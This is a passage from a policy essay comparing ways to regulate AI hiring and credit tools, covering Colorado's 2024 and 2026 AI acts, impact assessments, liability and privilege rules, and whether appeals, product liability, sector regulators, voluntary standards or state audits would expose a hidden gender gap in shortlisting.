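The best evidence for the complaint that companies could not tell what the 2024 act required comes from Colorado's own government. The legislature's analysts noted in 2025 that state agencies disagreed about which systems and practices the act covered. If the Judicial Department could not settle whether the act covered a case-management system, a restaurant chain would have struggled to do so for its scheduling software.

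However, the disagreement was mostly about which systems the act covered, and it has continued since the assessments were removed. The 2026 act applies when a tool "materially influences" a decision, and companies are now arguing about that phrase. Crenshaw describes a draft rule from October 2026 under which the state would presume such influence if the output was about the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed it and the decision agreed with it. Employers could rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the reviewer had independently examined substantial information.

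The Chamber objects that a careful recruiter who reaches the same conclusion as the tool would fall under the presumption. This is true, but without some presumption an employer could claim that its recruiters always decide for themselves, as many employers in New York probably do. EPIC and two other groups, by contrast, argued that the draft would still let deployers avoid responsibility.

A law can avoid much of this vagueness by specifying what the company must produce. An employer would have to guess how to comply with a duty to "manage reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination", but would know how to comply with a duty to "report the number of applicants and shortlisted candidates by sex every quarter", once "applicant" was defined. However, a precise rule covers only the harms that lawmakers thought of.

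### Paperwork, and evidence against its author

A company that assesses itself has little reason to look hard for faults. It can describe its policies, list its training courses and conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable. The impact assessment rules in Article 27 of the EU AI Act and in California allow this, and Colorado's would have allowed most of it.

Defenders of impact assessments reply that writing one makes a company's staff ask questions they would otherwise skip. This probably happens in some companies, particularly where an engineer already has doubts and needs a formal occasion to raise them. But the benefit is hard to verify from outside, and it is a weak reason to require a document every year. A requirement to record measurements would be harder to satisfy with empty phrases.

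Honest measurements create a different problem, because they can help someone sue the company that made them. Colorado's 2024 act offered some protection by keeping assessments that a deployer gave to the attorney general out of public records and preserving any lawyer-client privilege they had. In cases brought by the attorney general, a deployer that had fulfilled its duties was also presumed to have taken reasonable care. But a private lawsuit could still have brought the deployer's ordinary records into court.

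US credit law goes further by letting a lender that voluntarily tests its lending for discrimination keep the results from regulators and claimants, provided it corrects the likely violations it finds. But this privilege excludes tests that the law requires and analyses of existing loan files, so it would usually not cover routine monitoring of a credit-scoring model. Lawmakers could create a similar privilege for compulsory monitoring, limited to faults that the company corrects promptly, but some applicants could then no longer use the company's own figures to win compensation.

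Acting on an assessment's results also carries a risk, at least in the US. New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because hardly any Black candidates would have qualified. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that this discriminated against the firefighters who had passed. To discard the results lawfully, the city would have needed strong evidence that using them would have made it liable. An employer that finds a racial gap in its hiring tool's scores faces the same dilemma over whether to adjust them by race.

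This is the sensible part of the Justice Department's argument against Colorado's act. But the law can require a firm to measure a gap without requiring it to favour one group to close it. The software firm can look for a criterion that has little to do with the job, such as continuous employment, and drop it for everyone.

### Is existing discrimination law enough?

Discrimination was illegal before anyone used AI to rank applicants, so many companies argue that a second set of rules is unnecessary. The 2026 act relies heavily on this view. It confirms that developers as well as deployers can be liable under Colorado's discrimination law and divides liability according to fault. It also voids contract terms that would shift liability for one party's discriminatory conduct to the other.

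These provisions could give the software firm a strong financial reason to test its tool, because it can no longer use a contract clause to make the supermarket chain pay for the firm's own mistakes. But that reason is weak if the firm doesn't expect anyone to sue.

Some applicants do manage to sue. Derek Mobley alleges that more than 100 employers rejected him after he applied through software from Workday, a large provider of personnel systems. In May 2025 a federal court in California allowed his age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminated. Mobley was unusual in having applied for enough jobs through one provider's software to notice a pattern.

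Discrimination law also works best when claimants have statistics, and rejected applicants rarely have them. The law does little to make anyone calculate a disparity, although it can punish one that has been proven.

### Would the alternatives reveal a hidden harm?

Other approaches could replace continuing assessment if they found the same problems. The warehouse example is a good test of whether they would, because no applicant or small employer can see the gap between women and men.

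| Approach | Who would look for the gap | Would it come to light? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and appeal | Nobody, unless someone counts the appeals | Rarely |
| Product liability | A claimant who already suspects a fault | No |
| Sector regulator | A supervisor with access to companies' records | Yes, where one exists and asks for group results |
| Voluntary standards | The company itself | Only at companies that choose to compare groups |
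| Audits by the state | A public authority | Yes, if somebody has kept the data |
| Continuing assessment by the provider | The provider, using employers' totals | Yes, if the law requires the comparison |

Notice and appeal, Colorado's new approach, helps when a decision rests on a mistake about one person. If the tool has confused an applicant with someone else, she can correct the record and ask for a human review. The approach is much less useful against a gap between groups. Employers rejected 840 women, and about 40 of them would have been shortlisted if the shortlisting rates had been equal, but nobody can tell which 40. If 5% of the rejected women appeal at random, only about two of the 42 appeals will come from those 40 women. A reviewer who reverses two of 42 decisions has no reason to suspect the tool.

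The state could learn more from appeals by requiring each employer to report how many it receives and their outcomes, broken down by sex and tool version. The figures would still depend on who appeals. The 2026 act requires deployers to keep records for three years, but only those needed to show compliance with it, which may not include every score.

Product liability covers physical harm better than discrimination. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A patient can claim compensation if defective diagnostic software injures her, and a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but people cannot use it to claim for discrimination alone.

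The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022 that could have helped rejected applicants. It would have let a court order the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence, and in some cases presume that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Even under the directive, a claimant would have had to make a plausible case before getting the evidence, and the applicant in the warehouse example would have had nothing to base one on.

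Sector regulators do better, since they can demand records from many companies without waiting for a claim. Colorado still uses one for insurance, where a 2021 law has the insurance commissioner write rules requiring insurers to check that their algorithms do not discriminate unfairly, including through ongoing monitoring. The 2026 act treats insurers subject to that law as complying with the act in their insurance business. The state has therefore kept continuing assessment for insurers, which already had a regulator, and removed it for employers, whose hiring no regulator routinely inspects.

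An exemption for supervised industries works only if the supervisor checks for the risks the law is meant to address. The 2026 act also exempts medical devices that the FDA oversees, but the FDA does not generally require their manufacturers to monitor how accurate an AI model remains in use.

Voluntary standards give good instructions to companies that want them. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) recommends measuring a system's risks and monitoring it after release, but lets companies decide how much risk to tolerate. Colorado's 2024 act gave companies a reason to use it. According to the legislature's summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a company had a defence if it followed a recognised framework and took specified measures to discover and correct violations. This defence was a sensible compromise between a voluntary standard and a detailed rule,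 but the 2026 act dropped it. Without it, the companies most likely to follow the framework are those that would have monitored their systems anyway.

In a state audit, the authority makes the comparison instead of the company. It could find some faults with test CVs, but it would need records from the provider and the employers to learn what happened to real applicants. If nobody had kept those records, the authority could not recreate them.

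The state therefore cannot replace the continuing duty, but could reduce it considerably. Employers would record the tool's version and the outcome of each application, and file totals by sex and occupation through the provider. The authority would compare the groups, publish the results and investigate large gaps. A supermarket chain would no longer have to write its own risk assessment, and the software firm would no longer assess its own product. The cost would move to the public budget, where it would be more visible but also easier to cut. Colorado has given its attorney general's department $46,190 and 0.4 of a full-time post for the whole of its new law.
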